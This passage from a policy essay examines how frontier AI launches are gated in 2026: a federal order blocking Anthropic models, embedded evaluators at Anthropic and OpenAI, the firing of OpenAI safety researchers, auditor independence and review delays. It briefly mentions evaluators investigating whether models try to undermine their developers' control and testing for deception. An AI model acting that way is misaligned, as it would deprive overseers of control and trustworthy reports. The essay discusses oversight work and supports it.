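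The legal basis was weak too. Export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that a model's future answers don't exist yet, so it is hard to say what Anthropic had exported. The government could have tried to control the models themselves, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

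The order still made the models unavailable. For a lab that earns $137 million a day, losing a fifth of its revenue for 19 days would cost about $520 million, more than 500 times New York's maximum fine. Other labs noticed the order. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted.

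The administration reportedly finalised its framework in early August but didn't publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, reaches the same conclusion about how the system works in practice. Both are consistent with Just Security's reading of the order, since a lab that has watched a rival lose its best model for 19 days may volunteer even if the law doesn't require it.

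The federal government has shown that it can stop a launch, which the states can't do, but unlike them it has no published rules. Secrecy also makes it almost impossible to see whether the federal review later weakens. If officials approved a favoured company's model after two days, outsiders wouldn't know what the review should have included or how long it should have taken.

### Evaluators inside the labs

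Outside testers used to get a finished model shortly before release, too late to catch problems like the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testers need to be inside the company while it trains and uses its models. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

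Anthropic announced its first arrangement in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has started giving this access to a team from METR, which will publish the team's reports on the company's risks. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them. The company can't veto a report, but it can require redactions in categories set beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

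OpenAI's arrangements, announced in November, are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to examine some of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. It states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

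| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Who sets the limits | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the individual assessors |
| What it can publish | Its findings, with redactions in set categories | Its findings, with redactions of confidential information | Its findings on released models only, with redactions |
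| Can it stop a launch? | No | No | No |

METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says this looks a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of all four organisations but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

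The limits on conversations with employees are a particular weakness. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo Research, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. They also can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

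These rules matter because the most useful evidence about a gate is often informal. For example, the claim that Microsoft was protecting its advantage over Okta came from a former employee's memory of a conversation. An assessor at OpenAI who heard a similar account could publish it only if OpenAI confirmed it or other evidence supported it.

The assessors do have one valuable right, to describe what they couldn't see. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. Its full findings will also go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company will read the parts that aren't public.

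METR has already used this right at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, but the redactions force readers to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. The "narrow" categories under which Anthropic could redact also turned out to cover a great deal.

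Earlier assessments gave companies more control. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR could disclose a company's non-public information only with that company's approval.

An assessor without a veto can still influence a launch by raising q, the chance that a violation has consequences. Suppose publication raises q from 10 to 50 percent. The EU's maximum fine for a lab with $50 billion in revenue is $1.5 billion, so the expected penalty would rise from $150 million to $750 million. Under New York's fine, it would rise from $100,000 to $500,000, which is negligible for a frontier lab. Better evidence therefore has little effect unless the penalty is large or investors and customers react strongly to bad news. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in real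 decisions.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, between Altman's pledge and the announcement of the four assessors, OpenAI said it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides' accounts.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

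Korbak said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

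Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a real confidentiality rule while trying to make a safety review work, especially if nobody has defined what an outside assessor may know. An outsider would need to know which rule each researcher broke and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches unrelated to safety to decide between the accounts, and OpenAI has published neither. There is good evidence that contact with METR played a part in at least one dismissal, since Korbak described what he was told and OpenAI's explanation doesn't rule it out. The evidence that OpenAI wanted to punish safety work is much weaker.

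Whatever the motive, the dismissals probably make assessors' work harder. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's communications about their departure had discouraged open disagreement. An employee deciding whether to tell an assessor about a rushed test now has a reason to keep quiet, as some of Boeing's certification staff did.

The law only partly protects employees who report dangers. In August the attorneys general had demanded that OpenAI not retaliate against anyone for protected whistleblowing. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a serious danger to state or federal authorities, or to managers and colleagues with the power to investigate it. It doesn't list private evaluators such as METR among the recipients of protected reports. A government that wants to rely on embedded assessors could add them to that list and define in advance what employees may share with them.

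### Can the assessors stay independent?

Critics doubt that the METR arrangement is a check at all. Before Anthropic announced the terms, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, too close to the company and too easy to remove. METR has told reporters that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR also discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some lab employees.

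METR's financial independence is less clear-cut. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, and METR refuses donations from AI companies and their staff, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). But METR acknowledges that labs have given it access and tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models. METR needs both for its research, and they would be expensive to buy.

METR disclosed that Anthropic had made heavy redactions, which counts against the idea that METR simply protects the company. SE Gyges's best point is that Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR whenever it likes. Amodei and Anthropic compare METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't make its examiners leave.

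Governments could make assessors more independent of the companies they assess by changing who chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories there normally hired their own auditors, as software vendors did under the Common Criteria. The experiment instead gave some factories a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund, whose readings other inspectors sometimes rechecked. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Random assignment would work less well at first for frontier AI models, because their abilities are harder to measure than pollution and few organisations are yet qualified to assess them.

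### Paperwork and delay

A legal requirement can also become a form that everybody signs. The Trump administration reasonably made this complaint about software attestations, because a supplier could attest to a careful process and still ship a badly designed product. But the administration removed the requirement instead of replacing the signature with a test. It is much harder to satisfy a reviewer with paperwork if they try an attack themselves, or pick a few of the company's exceptions and ask to see the fixes.

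Reviews also delay useful products. A model that helps hackers usually helps the people who repair software too, so each month of waiting leaves some flaws unfixed. But the delay can be shorter than the review, because an outside review can overlap with the lab's own final tests. If the review takes 30 days and the tests take 20, running them at the same time adds only 10 days.

The James Madison Institute favours a voluntary version, in which labs give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to models with important new abilities a few weeks before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed such testing since 2024. Voluntary testing needs no new law and probably works well with cooperative labs, but a careless lab can decline to take part.

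Any review with a deadline needs a rule for what happens when the reviewers miss it. If the rule lets the product launch, a government can weaken the review by cutting the reviewers' budget. If the rule blocks the launch until the review is finished, the same cut holds up every product, and companies will lobby for more reviewers. Blocking the launch is safer for the most dangerous models, provided the government can hire enough people to test them.

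### Politics and foreign rivals

A government that can block a launch can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. The James Madison Institute warns that a regulatory choke point will "inevitably become a tool of political power", whatever its designers intended. The order against Anthropic is a reason to take this warning seriously. Brennan Center (2026) called the episode chaotic and suggested that it might preview how the administration will regulate AI.

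The same episode weakens the argument against passing a licensing law. The government blocked two models without such a law, so refusing to pass one doesn't stop politicians from blocking launches. A statute could limit that power by requiring published criteria, written reasons, a decision by a fixed date and a quick appeal to a court. These requirements wouldn't stop a determined president from pressuring a company in private, but they would give the company grounds for a court challenge.

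Finally, a rule that binds only American labs could help their foreign competitors. Stratfor argues that the restrictions of June 2026 threatened to slow American innovation and hand Chinese companies a victory in developing models and selling them abroad. Foreign customers who lost access to Fable 5 overnight had good reason to want a supplier whose models Washington couldn't block.

A predictable review would do less damage than a sudden withdrawal, because customers could plan around it. The delays also don't accumulate across releases. If every release waits 30 days while the lab continues its research, the public version of its technology stays 30 days behind where it would have been, even after ten releases. The lab may lose some revenue and user feedback that would have helped with the next model, but a lab that was several months ahead would still be ahead.

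Whether foreign labs escape the rule depends on how legislators write it. The EU's laws apply to any company that sells in Europe, so a Chinese lab gains no advantage there over an American one. Such laws don't work for a model whose weights are free to download, since the developer may have no office, sales or assets that a regulator could act against.
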